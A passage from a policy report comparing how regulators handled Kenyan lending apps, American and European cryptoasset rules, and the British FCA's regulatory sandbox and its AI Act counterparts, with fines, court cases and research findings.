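The office had limited power to punish them. According to CIPIT, the commissioner first sends a company an enforcement notice listing what it must put right, and can impose a penalty if the company does not comply. The maximum penalty is 5 million shillings or 1% of the company's annual turnover, whichever is lower. A lender could therefore harass people until it received a notice, then stop and pay no penalty. Whitepath received a notice in January 2023 and did not comply, so the commissioner fined it 5 million shillings, about $37,000, that April.

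Later in 2023 the office imposed a fine of 2,975,000 shillings on Mulla Pride, which ran two other lending apps. The company had used contact details obtained from third parties to send threatening messages, according to Kenya News Agency's *ODPC issues penalty notices totaling Sh 9,375,000*. In 2024 the company closed its offices on the day investigators were due to visit over another complaint. MZIZI Africa's *Caleb Sigei vs. Mulla Pride Ltd* reports that the commissioner ordered the company to pay 250,000 shillings and recommended prosecuting its directors for obstruction.

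Complaints about Whitepath also continued after the fine. In 2025 the office ordered the company to pay 250,000 shillings, about $2,000, after it listed a man as a borrower's guarantor without asking him. Collectors called him when the borrower defaulted, according to TechCabal's *Kenyan digital lender Whitepath fined $2,000 for unlawful data use* (2025).

### Licences for lenders

In December 2021, Parliament gave the central bank power to license digital lenders. The central bank published draft rules within weeks (Muiruri, 2021, *CBK stops digital lenders from calling customer contacts in debt collection*). It announced the final version in March 2022, only about three months after Parliament acted (*Publication of Regulations for Digital Credit Providers and Commencement of their Supervision*, 2022).

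The rules banned lenders from shaming customers and from calling or messaging people in customers' contact lists. They also stopped lenders from reporting debts of up to 1,000 shillings, then about $9, to credit bureaus. The Standard's *Central Bank rescues borrowers from fangs of digital loan sharks* reported that lenders could not read a customer's contacts in order to message those people after a default. That wording could allow lenders to use the contacts for scoring, although Business Today described a complete ban on reading them. Google largely closed this gap in 2023 by barring loan apps in its app store from reading contacts at all.

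A lender also needed a data protection certificate to get a licence, according to Nation's *Digital lenders probed over breach of personal data*. This requirement probably gave the data commissioner more influence than her fines did, since a lender can absorb a $37,000 fine more easily than the loss of its business.

Licensing has been slow. By July 2026 the central bank had received more than 800 applications and licensed 252 lenders, according to its *Licensing of Digital Credit Providers* (2026). Most of the remaining applicants had not yet supplied documents. Lenders that applied by a September 2022 deadline could keep operating while they waited, much like the British peer-to-peer platforms with interim permissions.

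Outstanding digital loans in Kenya doubled in the year to June 2026, reaching 153.8 billion shillings (about $1.18 billion), according to The Rio Times' *Kenya Digital Loan Book Doubles in a Year* (2026). Licensed lenders' loans average about 18,000 shillings, because many of these lenders now finance businesses, education and equipment as well as making small personal loans.

The 2021 law applied to "digital" lenders, and companies disagreed about who counted as one. In 2024 Parliament replaced the word with "non deposit taking", so that the law would depend on what a lender did rather than the technology it used. Draft rules published in 2025 would require lenders with at least 20 million shillings in capital, borrowings or loans to get a licence, and smaller ones to register, according to TechCabal's *Kenya’s central bank to licence non-bank lenders with loan books exceeding $155,000*.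 The rules were still a draft in June 2026, when the central bank published a *Regulatory Impact Assessment* (2026) of them. In November 2026 the government nominated Lydia Chelagat as the next data protection commissioner, subject to a vote in Parliament (Ngugi, 2026, *Lydia Chelagat Nominated as Kenya’s Data Commissioner to Succeed Immaculate Kassait*).

### Why the letter worked and the absence of oversight did not

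| Date | M-Pesa | Lending apps |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | March 2007 | About 2014 |
| Mass use | By May 2008, with 2.5 million active customers | About 2020, with more than 2 million borrowers |
| First formal act by a regulator | February 2007, the letter of no objection | April 2020, the ban on reporting to credit bureaus |
| Binding rules in force | 2014, under the 2011 Act | March 2022 according to the central bank, or 22 April according to Kenya's official law database |

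Regulation lagged M-Pesa by about six years and the lending apps by about two. M-Pesa still did less harm, largely because the central bank had been watching it since before the launch. The bank received monthly figures, and Safaricom asked for its approval before adding services such as salary payments. Nobody had to tell the central bank about a new lending app, so officials learned about problems mainly from complaints.

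The central bank also had only one large company to deal with. Safaricom had a telecoms licence, a valuable brand and a foreign shareholder that cared about its reputation, so it had a lot to lose by breaking its promises. The central bank could not have managed hundreds of small lenders by letter, and some of them could disappear and return under another name. Even in 2008, central bank officials wondered what they would do about an applicant without Safaricom's standing. Such letters have another weakness, as Zain's complaint suggests, because a regulator that decides case by case can give the first company a long head start.

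The companies also had different incentives in how they used personal data. Safaricom held records of every transfer, but it earned money when people trusted the service enough to use it again, and the central bank could ask to see the records. A lender with a copy of somebody's contacts could make money by misusing them, and the people it called were not its customers, so they could not respond by switching to a competitor.

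But lending is riskier than moving money, so the comparison is not entirely fair to the apps. A letter like Safaricom's might have stopped the calls to relatives, but it would not have stopped people from borrowing too much. Bateman and colleagues blame some of Kenya's rising debt on M-Shwari, a loan and savings service that runs on M-Pesa, even though the central bank already supervised the bank that owns it.

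The central bank might still have acted sooner without writing to every lender. The apps generally paid out loans through M-Pesa and found most of their customers through Google's app store. In early 2023, Google began asking Kenyan loan apps for proof that they had a licence or had applied for one. Safaricom would have needed only a public list of registered lenders to make a similar check in 2016 or 2017, and the central bank would have learned how many lenders there were.

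## Cryptoassets and regulation through enforcement

Kenya's central bank set conditions for M-Pesa before the service opened, but American officials mostly dealt with cryptoassets by using laws from the 1930s to sue companies that had already sold them. A cryptoasset is a digital token whose ownership is recorded on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly so that no single company controls it. The first cryptoasset, Bitcoin, started in January 2009.

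Lawsuits let the SEC act without waiting for Congress. But the agency abandoned its most important cases when its leadership changed in 2025, and in December 2026 most tokens in the United States still had no federal rules written for them.

### Token sales and The DAO

In a token sale, a group announces a project, usually software, and sells tokens to pay for it. Some buyers want to use the tokens in the finished product, but many buy them because they expect the price to rise. Most sellers did not register with the SEC and published only a "white paper" describing their plans.

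The DAO was an investment fund that ran as a program on the Ethereum blockchain. Staff at Slock.it, a German company, wrote the program. In April and May 2016, the DAO sold tokens for about $150 million worth of ether, Ethereum's currency. Token holders were to share any profits and vote on which projects to fund. In June, an attacker used a flaw in the code to divert about a third of the money. Ethereum's developers then altered the blockchain so that holders could get their ether back.

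In July 2017 the SEC (2017) published a report concluding that The DAO's tokens were securities. It used the *Howey* test, which had also caught Prosper's loan notes in 2008. The test comes from a 1946 Supreme Court case about a Florida company that sold strips of orange grove, along with a contract to look after the trees. A deal is an "investment contract", and therefore a security, if it has all four of these features:

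| Part of the test | The orange groves | The DAO |
|---|---|---|
| An investment of money | Buyers paid for strips of land | Buyers paid in ether, which counted because it had value |
| In a common enterprise | The company pooled the fruit from all the strips | The program pooled the ether to fund projects |
| With an expectation of profit | Buyers received a share of the proceeds | Slock.it's publicity told buyers that projects could earn them a return |
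| From the efforts of others | The company grew, picked and sold the fruit | Slock.it's founders and the "curators" they chose ran the fund |

The last part was the hardest to establish, because The DAO's holders could vote. The SEC answered that the votes gave them little control, since curators decided which proposals reached a vote and thousands of pseudonymous holders could hardly organise against the curators. By this reasoning, a token might not be a security if its holders really ran the project, or if nobody in particular did. In 2018 a senior SEC official said, in a speech that did not bind the agency, that ether no longer looked like a security because no central group was responsible for its success.

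The SEC charged nobody over The DAO. Its report served as guidance, warning other sellers without punishing one that had no reason to expect punishment. But the SEC said that whether any other token was a security would depend on the particular facts, so each seller had to apply the test to its own token. By most counts, token sales raised more money in 2018 than in 2017.

### Ripple

On 22 December 2020 the SEC sued Ripple, a San Francisco payments company, and two of its executives. The SEC alleged that Ripple had raised more than $1.3 billion since 2013 by selling a token called XRP without registering it. Several exchanges stopped trading XRP, and its price fell by more than half within about a week. People who already owned the token, whom securities law was supposed to protect, bore much of that loss.

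In July 2023, Judge Analisa Torres ruled partly for the SEC and partly for Ripple. She found that Ripple's sales to institutions, which Cryptometer's *SEC vs. Ripple Is Finally Over* puts at about $728 million, were investment contracts. Those buyers had dealt with Ripple directly and could expect it to use their money to make XRP more valuable. Ripple's sales through exchanges were not investment contracts, because buyers there could not tell whether they were paying Ripple or a stranger. Securities law therefore protected hedge funds that bought from Ripple but not ordinary people buying on an app. Less than three weeks later, Jed Rakoff, another judge in the same court, rejected the distinction between direct and exchange sales in a case against Terraform Labs.

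Judge Torres fined Ripple $125,035,150 in August 2024 and barred it from breaking the registration rules again. She refused to make Ripple hand over its gains because the SEC had not proved that investors were harmed, according to Fenwick's *SEC v. Ripple Decision Makes Waves in Digital Assets Enforcement*. The fine was about 17% of the proceeds from the unlawful sales, so Ripple kept most of them.

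Both sides appealed. After the change of administration in 2025, they agreed to settle if Torres lifted her order and cut the fine to $50 million, but she refused, according to PYMNTS's *Ripple and SEC End Legal Battle by Dropping Appeals*. They dropped the appeals on 7 August 2025, which left the fine and the order in place, according to the SEC's *Ripple Labs, Inc., Bradley Garlinghouse, and Christian A. Larsen* (2025). No appeal court therefore decided in this case whether Torres or Rakoff was right. The case lasted more than four and a half years, longer than the average federal rule took to make in the GAO's 2009 study.

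### Coinbase

Coinbase, the largest American crypto exchange, asked the SEC in July 2022 to write rules for cryptoassets. Its petition contained 50 questions, including how to tell which tokens were securities. The SEC had not answered when it sued the company on 6 June 2023. According to NYU SEED, a database at New York University, the SEC accused Coinbase of running an exchange, a broker and a clearing agency without registering as any of them. In the stock market, different firms usually do these jobs, partly so that the firm matching trades does not also hold the customers' money.

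The SEC rejected the petition that December, saying that existing law was workable and that it had other priorities. Coinbase challenged the refusal, and in January 2025 a federal appeals court found the SEC's reasons inadequate. The court told the agency to explain its decision more fully but did not order it to write rules.

The lawsuit was going fairly well for the SEC. In March 2024 the trial judge let most of it proceed, although she threw out a claim about Coinbase's wallet software. On 7 January 2025 she allowed Coinbase to appeal part of that ruling, according to Charltons Quantum, a law firm's site. Two weeks later a new administration took office and the SEC set up a "Crypto Task Force" to develop rules. On 27 February the SEC dropped the suit. It said this would help it reform its approach, according to SKrypto's *SEC v. Coinbase. SEC Leaves the Field*, and did not say that its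 legal case was weak.

Coinbase thus won without any court deciding which of the tokens it sold were securities. The SEC dropped other crypto cases around the same time. It also closed an investigation of the crypto business of Robinhood, a trading app, less than a year after telling the company it might sue, according to Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for February 2025* (2025).

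### FTX and the missing $8 billion

While the SEC was suing Ripple and considering Coinbase's petition, a larger disaster was developing at FTX, an exchange in the Bahamas that Sam Bankman-Fried had founded in 2019. Customers deposited money and tokens there to trade. Bankman-Fried also owned a trading firm, Alameda Research, and FTX's software let Alameda's account go billions of dollars below zero. Alameda was in effect borrowing other customers' deposits, which it spent on investments, loan repayments, property and political donations.

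In early November 2022 a news site reported that much of Alameda's assets consisted of a token FTX had created. Customers rushed to withdraw their money, and FTX could not pay. It filed for bankruptcy on 11 November, owing customers about $8 billion that it did not have. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

The bankruptcy managers recovered far more than expected. Under the plan a court approved in October 2024, most customers were to receive about 119% of what their accounts had been worth on the day of the bankruptcy. But cryptoasset prices had been very low that day. Someone who had kept one bitcoin at FTX was due about $20,000, although a bitcoin cost more than $60,000 by the time the court approved the plan.

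Authorities could have used existing law against FTX in several ways. Fraud law plainly applied, but prosecutors got most of the evidence they needed after the collapse. The SEC could have sued FTX as an unregistered exchange, as it later sued Coinbase, but to win it would have had to prove that the tokens were securities and that it had jurisdiction over an offshore company that officially turned Americans away. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees American derivatives markets, could punish fraud in ordinary sales of bitcoin but had no power to license or inspect the exchanges where those sales took place.

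Two of FTX's subsidiaries give the best indication of what would have protected its customers. LedgerX, an American derivatives business, had to keep customers' assets separate from its own under CFTC rules, and it stayed solvent. FTX Japan had a similar duty, which Japan introduced after earlier exchange failures, and its customers could withdraw their assets again from February 2023. Both subsidiaries were small and had been separate companies before FTX bought them, which may also have helped. Still, both regulators had protected customers by requiring a specific precaution in advance, without needing to decide whether a token was a security.

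A licence alone did not prevent FTX's collapse. The Bahamas had passed a law for crypto businesses in 2020 and registered FTX's local company under it.

### The argument over "regulation by enforcement"

Critics of the SEC use the phrase "regulation through enforcement" for an agency that makes policy by suing companies when it could write rules. Other regulators do something similar, including the European data protection authorities that have ordered chatbot companies to comply with a general privacy law.

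The SEC's first defence is that Congress had already legislated. The Supreme Court made the *Howey* test flexible so that promoters could not escape the law by giving an investment a new form. A precise list of regulated tokens would have encouraged people to design something just outside it. In 1947 the Court also allowed agencies to develop policy case by case. Gary Gensler, who led the SEC from 2021 to January 2025, argued that most tokens were securities and that companies understood the law but didn't want the expense of obeying it.

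Enforcement can also be fast. In February 2023 Kraken, a competitor of Coinbase, settled a case on the day the SEC filed it. Kraken paid $30 million and closed a service that paid American customers a return on their tokens. No new rule could have closed the service so quickly. But Kraken chose not to fight, and a suit can take much longer when a company does, as in the Ripple case.

The critics reply that a company may know that a law applies to it and still have no practical way to comply. A registered stock exchange can generally list only securities whose issuers have registered them, and almost no token issuers had. If Coinbase had registered as a stock exchange, it could have listed very few tokens. Gensler told Congress in May 2021 that crypto exchanges had no regulatory framework at the SEC or the CFTC, yet two years later the SEC sued Coinbase for failing to register as an exchange.

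Some of the strongest criticism came from inside the SEC. According to Morrison Foerster, Commissioner Hester Peirce, who led the new task force, described the agency's record on crypto as one of "legal imprecision and commercial impracticality". FX News Group's *SEC confirms dismissal of lawsuit against Coinbase* quotes Mark Uyeda, then the acting chairman, complaining that the SEC had expressed its views through lawsuits "without engaging the general public". If the SEC had proposed a rule instead, customers, competitors and state officials could have commented on it.

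The complaint about lack of notice is more convincing for exchanges than for companies that sold their own tokens. After July 2017, the SEC had warned anyone who raised money from investors by promising to build something. But an exchange listing hundreds of tokens had to judge each one under a test on which two judges of the same court disagreed.

The events of 2025 also showed that regulation through lawsuits is easy to reverse, which matters to people who favour strict regulation. A new chairman can drop a lawsuit in weeks, whereas repealing a rule usually takes the full rulemaking procedure. Peirce said that the SEC would still sue "in appropriate cases", according to Reed Smith's *End of an era*. But companies that had settled earlier had paid fines and closed services, while Coinbase paid no fine and kept its business, so its competitors may well conclude that it is worth fighting a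 lawsuit until the next election.

### Europe's written rules

The European Commission proposed a full set of crypto rules in September 2020, and the EU adopted the Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA) in May 2023. MiCA avoids most of the American argument because it applies to tokens that securities law does not already cover. A firm that trades, holds or advises on such tokens needs a licence whatever the tokens are for, and a licence from one member state is valid in all of them. Exchanges must keep customers' assets separate from their own and may not use them, a precaution missing at FTX. Those who sell tokens to the public must publish a white paper with specified contents, and are liable if it misleads buyers.

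The rules for stablecoins, tokens designed to keep a constant value such as one dollar, applied from 30 June 2024. The rest applied from 30 December 2024, but firms already operating legally could continue until 1 July 2026 or until a regulator decided their application, as Digital Watch's *Unlicensed crypto exchanges to be barred from EU under MiCA rules* explains. Member states could set earlier deadlines.

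Many firms were still not ready a week before the final deadline, when Euronews published *New EU crypto rules could force hundreds of firms to exit* (2026). The EU's securities regulator, ESMA (2026), told firms without a licence to stop accepting European customers immediately and wind down in an orderly way, and acknowledged that some were "significant providers". It had already warned investors in its *Statement on the end of transitional periods under MiCA* (2026) to check the register before sending money to any company. Britain's experience with Collateral suggests that such a register helps only if the regulator controls what goes into it.

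Europe's approach was orderly but slow. FTX failed more than two years after the Commission proposed MiCA and more than two years before its main rules applied, so MiCA did not protect European customers of FTX's offshore exchange.

### American stablecoins

Congress has passed one major crypto law, the GENIUS Act, which President Trump signed on 18 July 2025. It covers stablecoins used for payments. For each one-dollar token it has issued, a company must hold at least one dollar in cash, short-term government debt or similarly safe assets, and it must publish what it holds every month. The issuer must redeem tokens for dollars and may not pay interest on them. If the issuer fails, token holders have first claim on the reserves.

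An earlier enforcement case had shown why such a law might be useful. In 2021 the CFTC fined Tether, the largest issuer, $41 million for claiming that dollars fully backed its tokens. The agency found that Tether had held enough dollars on only about 28% of the days in a 26-month period between 2016 and 2018. The fine punished Tether for its false claim, but no American law at the time required other issuers to hold full reserves.

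The Act takes effect on 18 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *GENIUS Act Sets Jan. 18, 2027, Start for Payment Stablecoin Issuer Regime* (2026). In October 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, finished its rules on reserves, redemption and capital. They cover banks' subsidiaries, foreign issuers and nonbank companies that obtain federal approval. Separate rules against money laundering will follow, according to *OCC Issues Final Rule Implementing GENIUS Act Stablecoin Framework* (2026).

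### The stalled market structure bill

A broader bill, the Digital Asset Market Clarity Act, would divide the regulation of other tokens between the SEC and the CFTC and give the CFTC most of the work. Opponents say the industry wants this because the CFTC is much smaller, which crypto executives deny, according to NPR's *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate* (2026). Democrats also feared that companies could escape securities law by turning shares into tokens. The bill's main Senate supporter, Cynthia Lummis, insists that it already covers anything equivalent to a security.

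The House passed a version of the CLARITY Act in July 2025. On 15 September 2026, a Senate vote to take up the bill fell about ten votes short of the 60 needed. The bill will expire on 3 January 2027 unless the Senate acts, and Democrats, who won both chambers in November, will then control Congress. In *Will the CLARITY Act Pass Before the New Congress Takes Over*, Daodu (2026) thinks a rewritten Democratic bill is more likely than passage of the current one before it expires.

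The SEC has meanwhile begun writing the rules that it refused to write for Coinbase in 2023. In March 2026 it published a new interpretation of how *Howey* applies to cryptoassets, according to Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Proposes Regulation Crypto Assets* (2026). On 18 August it proposed 401 pages of rules. Davis Wright Tremaine's *SEC Proposes New Rules for Investment Contracts Involving Crypto Assets* (2026) links the proposal to the delay in Congress. Under the proposed rules, a start-up could raise up to $5 million over four years without full registration, and other projects up to $75 million a year.

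Under the proposal, a company could also leave securities law by certifying that it had finished, or permanently stopped, the work it promised buyers (Croke Fairchild, *SEC Proposes “Regulation Crypto Assets”*, 2026). This follows from the fourth part of the *Howey* test, since buyers would no longer depend on the company's efforts. But the rules would not define "investment contract", the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out, so who needs the exemptions would still depend on the 1946 test.

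In November Democratic senators asked the SEC to withdraw the proposal, arguing that it gives crypto special treatment with less oversight. They also objected to a five-year exemption, released in September, for platforms that trade tokenised shares. *Senate Banking Democrats Urge SEC Chair Atkins to Withdraw Regulation Crypto Assets* (2026) reports that the agency declined to comment.

### How long cryptoassets waited

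| Date | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | January 2009, Bitcoin | January 2009, Bitcoin |
| Mass use | By 2018, a rough estimate | By 2018, a rough estimate |
| First formal act by a regulator | December 2013, a warning to consumers from the European Banking Authority | March 2013, Treasury guidance on money laundering, followed for token sales by the SEC's report of July 2017 |
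| Binding rules in force | June 2024 for stablecoins, December 2024 for other tokens, with a transition until July 2026 | January 2027 for stablecoins, none yet for most other tokens |

The estimate of mass use comes from an online survey published by the bank ING in 2018, in which about 9% of Europeans and 8% of Americans said they owned cryptocurrency. Online surveys probably overstate ownership, but even a quarter of those figures would mean millions of people. Europe's lag was therefore between six and seven years for most tokens. The American lag had passed eight years by December 2026, although some states acted earlier, including New York, which has licensed crypto businesses since 2015.

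If the SEC had started writing rules when Coinbase petitioned for them in July 2022, and had taken the average time to finish them, they would have been final in the middle of 2026. That would have been too late for FTX's customers, who lost access to their money in November 2022. But companies would now have a final rule to follow, instead of a proposal published four years after the petition.

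## The British regulatory sandbox and its copies for AI

In 2016 Britain's FCA opened the first regulatory sandbox, a scheme that let firms test products on real customers under supervision. It was meant to tell firms the regulator's view of their products much earlier than in the United States, where crypto companies often learned the SEC's view from a lawsuit. The idea came from Mark Walport, then the British government's chief scientific adviser, who took it from clinical trials of medicines (Ahern 2025, *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*).

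A sandbox seems to address Collingridge's dilemma, because the regulator can learn about a product while it is still small enough to change. But researchers have mostly studied whether sandboxes help firms raise money, and they know much less about whether sandboxes help customers.

### How a firm enters, tests and leaves

The FCA judges applicants by five criteria. The product must be meant for the British market and fall within the FCA's remit, or be useful to firms the FCA regulates. It must be new or significantly different from what is already on sale. It must benefit consumers, for example through lower prices or better security. The firm must need the sandbox, which is harder to show if it already has a large compliance department or its own supervisor at the FCA. The firm must also be ready to test, with a clear plan, enough money and a way to compensate customers if something goes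 wrong.

An accepted firm gets a case officer, who helps it design the test. A start-up that wants to carry out a regulated activity must still apply for authorisation, which the FCA restricts to the agreed test, with requirements in proportion to it.

The FCA's *Regulatory Sandbox* page lists several other tools. The FCA can give a firm individual guidance on how it would interpret its rules in the firm's test. It can waive or modify one of its rules if the rule is too difficult to meet, but it cannot waive national or international law. If neither works, it can issue a "no enforcement action" letter, which lasts only as long as the test and covers only disciplinary action by the FCA, so customers can still claim against the firm. The CFPB issued a similar letter in 2017 to Upstart, an American lender that uses machine learning.

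Every firm must have an exit plan so that it can end the test at any time with as little harm to customers as possible. Other safeguards depend on the product, and the FCA's *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017) gives examples. One firm promised to sell a customer's home within 90 days or lend the customer 95% of the home's value without interest. The FCA made the firm hold extra capital in case too many homes failed to sell. Firms that used digital currencies to send money abroad often had to guarantee a full refund if the money went missing.

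Another firm was testing fully automated financial advice. Its software sent customers a report as soon as they had answered its questions, with an instruction not to act on it yet. A qualified adviser then checked the report, and customers waited for a second message confirming that the advice was suitable. This let the firm test the whole automated process without customers acting on faulty advice.

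Tests in the early years lasted about six months. Each firm then sent the FCA a report on the results and could apply for full authorisation, change the product or drop it. Three quarters of the first group of firms completed their tests, and about 90% of those continued towards a wider launch. One firm used its exit plan because too few customers had signed up.

Nine of the first 50 firms never managed to test anything. Some could not reach agreement with a partner they needed. Banks refused to open accounts for others, especially those that used blockchains. Firms that wanted to underwrite insurance themselves often couldn't meet the initial requirements for insurers, even for a small test, and had to work with an established insurer instead.

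### How many firms get in

The figures below come from a freedom of information response by the FCA (2026). They leave out January to March 2023.

| Period | Applications | Accepted | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven cohorts, 2016 to 2021 | 501 | 166 | 33% |
| After the last cohort, to December 2022 | 77 | 2 | 3% |
| April 2023 to March 2024 | 43 | 4 | 9% |
| April 2024 to March 2025 | 52 | 16 | 31% |
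| April 2025 to March 2026 | 142 | 14 | 10% |

At first the FCA accepted firms in cohorts. In 2021 it began taking applications all year round, as the Kalifa Review of British financial technology had recommended (King, *FCA opens up regulatory sandbox*). The very low figure for the following period may be partly due to how the FCA counts firms, because it lists a firm as accepted only once the firm starts testing.

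Applications nearly tripled in the latest year, but the FCA accepted slightly fewer firms than the year before. The FCA's *Theme 4* page lists the most common reasons for refusal as the firm not needing the sandbox's support (59% of refusals) and the product not being a genuine innovation (58%). Many applicants were therefore refused for both reasons. In nearly ten years the sandbox has accepted only a little over 200 firms and products.

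### Does the sandbox help firms raise money?

The ScaleUp Institute, which supports growing British companies, reports in *Scaleup programmes* that around 80% of firms accepted into the sandbox were still operating, compared with 57% of those the FCA had refused. But the FCA tries to choose good firms, so some of that gap would probably have existed without the sandbox.

Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2024), in *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding*, tried to separate the effect of the sandbox from the effect of the FCA's choice of firms. The first five cohorts entered at different times between November 2016 and April 2019, so they compared how much capital firms raised after entry with how much was raised at the same time by firms that had not yet entered. Every firm eventually passed the FCA's selection, so the two groups should be fairly similar.

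An earlier version of the study, *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020), describes a sample of 56 start-ups, with quarterly figures on their fundraising from 2014 to mid-2019. The timing of entry was mostly unrelated to a firm's age, location or stage of business, and firms about to enter were not already raising more than those that entered later. As a second test, the economists matched 54 of the start-ups with 158 financial technology firms that never entered the sandbox, using age, industry, location, stage of business and the sex of the chief executive.

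Both comparisons gave nearly the same result. Firms raised about 15% more capital after entering the sandbox, or roughly $700,000 on an average deal. Their chance of raising any money in a given quarter rose by about half, from 6.1% to 9.2%, according to the economists' VoxEU article. The 2024 article also reports that sandbox firms were more likely to survive and took out more patents.

The 15% figure is less reliable than the change in the chance of raising money. Most firms raised nothing in most quarters, and a percentage increase from zero is undefined. In the 2020 version, the economists therefore added one to every amount before taking logarithms, which makes the result depend partly on whether the amounts are recorded in dollars or in millions of dollars.

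Cornelli and colleagues suggest two reasons for the increase. One is that investors know little about a new firm and take its acceptance by the FCA as a sign of quality. The effect was larger for younger and smaller firms, and more of the money came from first-time and American investors, who would have known least about the firms. Most of the gain came in the first two quarters after entry, when many tests were still running, so investors were probably responding more to the acceptance than to the test results.

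The other proposed reason is that case officers make regulation cheaper and less uncertain. Firms whose chief executives had a background in financial law gained less from the sandbox, which fits this explanation.

However, Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022), in *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry*, found no such gain. They compared 38 sandbox start-ups with 38 similar companies. The sandbox firms raised money in 17.4% of quarters and the others in 12.8%, but the sandbox firms' rate was slightly higher before they entered (19.6%) than afterwards (16.2%). This suggests that the FCA picked firms that were already good at raising money.

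Hellmann and colleagues' result was similar when they compared sandbox firms only with one another, as Cornelli and colleagues had done, so the comparison group doesn't explain the disagreement. Hellmann and colleagues think it comes partly from how each study adjusted for firms' age and other characteristics. The samples had only 38 and 56 firms, so a few large deals could also affect the results. The sandbox may well help firms raise money, but the evidence is weaker than the 2024 article alone would suggest.

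Hellmann and colleagues found signs that the sandbox benefited other firms too. Two or three quarters after a firm entered the sandbox, more new companies appeared in its industry, and a year after it entered, more of its competitors raised money. Competitors may learn from a sandbox firm what the FCA will accept. But the researchers checked several time gaps and found a clear effect at only a few, so some of these results could be due to chance.

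### Customers and rules

None of these studies shows whether customers were better protected. Cornelli and colleagues used records of investment deals, which do not cover customers' complaints or losses. They wrote in 2020 that it was too early to judge the effects on consumers or financial stability, and that their results did not prove that sandboxes benefit society overall. Extra capital could even harm customers if it helps a firm sell a bad product to more people.

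The FCA reported in 2017 that every test had followed its standard safeguards. That is reassuring about the tests, but it is not evidence of how customers fared after firms launched their products more widely. Finding that out would require comparing complaints and losses at former sandbox firms with those at similar firms that never took part.

There is also little evidence that the sandbox has led to better rules. The FCA says it uses what it learns from the sandbox when it makes policy, and it set up a cohort for stablecoins partly for this purpose. In February 2026 it chose four of 20 applicants, including the banking app Revolut, to help test its proposed rules, according to Financial IT's *FCA Selects 4 Firms To Test Stablecoin Innovation In Its Regulatory Sandbox* (2026). If the tests reveal problems, the FCA can correct the rules before the whole industry has to follow them.

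But a regulator learns from a sandbox only about the firms that apply. Britain's buy now, pay later lenders had little reason to apply, because they didn't need the FCA's permission. Nearly five years after the sandbox opened, the FCA still lacked good figures on them.

### The main objections

Sandboxes are expensive for the number of firms they help, because each test needs close supervision. In Britain, levies on regulated firms fund the FCA, so established companies help to fund their new competitors. A regulator can answer questions from many more firms through an ordinary advice service. The FCA's *Innovation Hub* page reports that its innovation services had supported 867 firms by the end of 2022, and only 168 of the firms and products it counted had been in the sandbox. Supporters can reply that a regulator can't watch people use a product through advice alone, and that a test may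 also help other firms, as Hellmann and colleagues suggest.

Some critics worry that customers will take acceptance as a sign that a product is safe. The FCA tells applicants that it will not endorse their business, but this doesn't seem to have stopped people from seeing acceptance as an endorsement. Firms that Deloitte interviewed in 2018 felt that getting into the sandbox had made them more credible to investors and customers. Cornelli and colleagues' main explanation for their results is also that investors treat acceptance as a mark of quality.

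Ordinary customers are less able than investors to examine a firm before dealing with it, so they may rely more on the regulator's apparent approval.

Accepted firms also get free advice that their competitors do not. *The Sandbox Paradox*, from the Mercatus Center, a research institute at George Mason University that generally favours free markets, warns of favouritism. It recommends letting in as many qualified firms as possible and allowing industry groups to manage entry for their members. Hester Peirce of the SEC warned in 2018 that regulators running a sandbox could become gatekeepers and slow innovation. Letting in more firms would make the scheme fairer, but it would cost more unless the regulator supervised each test less closely.

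Countries may also compete for business by making their sandboxes lenient. By 2021 there were 73 sandboxes in 57 countries, according to Hellmann and colleagues, and governments often promote them to attract companies. The British sandbox gives some protection against this because firms still need authorisation and the FCA cannot set aside the law. Other countries have been more willing to relax rules. None of the studies discussed here measured whether customers suffered as a result, so the danger is plausible but unproven.

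### Sandboxes under the EU's AI Act

The EU's 2024 AI Act imposes its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness or screen job applicants. Article 57 requires each member state to have at least one sandbox where companies can test AI systems before selling them. Companies do not have to take part, and small firms and start-ups have priority.

The original deadline was 2 August 2026. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 delayed it, along with other parts of the Act, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. Member states now have until 2 August 2027, according to SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms*.

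Spain was one of the first countries to start an AI sandbox. It opened for testing in April 2025 with 12 of the 44 projects that had applied. These included systems for credit rating, facial recognition and checking job applications. Ahern found other countries at very different stages in June 2025. There does not seem to be a reliable count of the sandboxes open by late 2026.

The company and the national authority first agree on a plan. The company can then test its system in a simulation or, if the country allows it, on a limited number of real users. At the end, the company receives a report on what it did and learned. The bodies that later check whether the product complies with the Act must take the report into account, but the report does not certify compliance.

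This may make the sandbox less attractive than following the EU's technical standards for AI. A company that meets an official standard is presumed to comply with the parts of the Act that the standard covers. But in 2025 the standards were behind schedule. Ahern expects that large companies with good lawyers will often skip the sandbox, while small ones may find the standards too hard to apply without help.

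### Fines and personal data

A company that follows its plan and the authority's guidance in good faith cannot be fined under the AI Act for what happens in the sandbox. Article 57 extends this protection to other laws, including data protection law, but only if the authority responsible for that law actively helped supervise the test and gave guidance on compliance. An authority can still find that the company broke the law, and people harmed by the test can still claim compensation. Ahern suggests requiring companies to carry insurance for such claims.

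Data protection law still applies inside the sandbox. Article 59 of the Act makes an exception that lets companies reuse personal data collected for another purpose, but only for systems developed in the public interest in certain areas, such as health, energy, transport and public services. The company must keep the data in a separate, protected environment and delete it afterwards.

Consumer lending is not on the list. A bank that wanted to develop a loan model using old customer records would therefore need another lawful basis, even in a sandbox. Ahern thinks the conditions may be so burdensome that the exception will attract few companies.

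Experts disagree about how far an authority can relax the AI Act itself. Ahern thinks the relevant duties generally still apply during a test, although companies are protected against fines. Buscemi, Simonetto and colleagues write in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes* (2025) that authorities may temporarily excuse companies from some duties, such as keeping certain records. This disagreement makes it hard for a small company to know what it will gain by taking part.

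### Do regulators have the staff?

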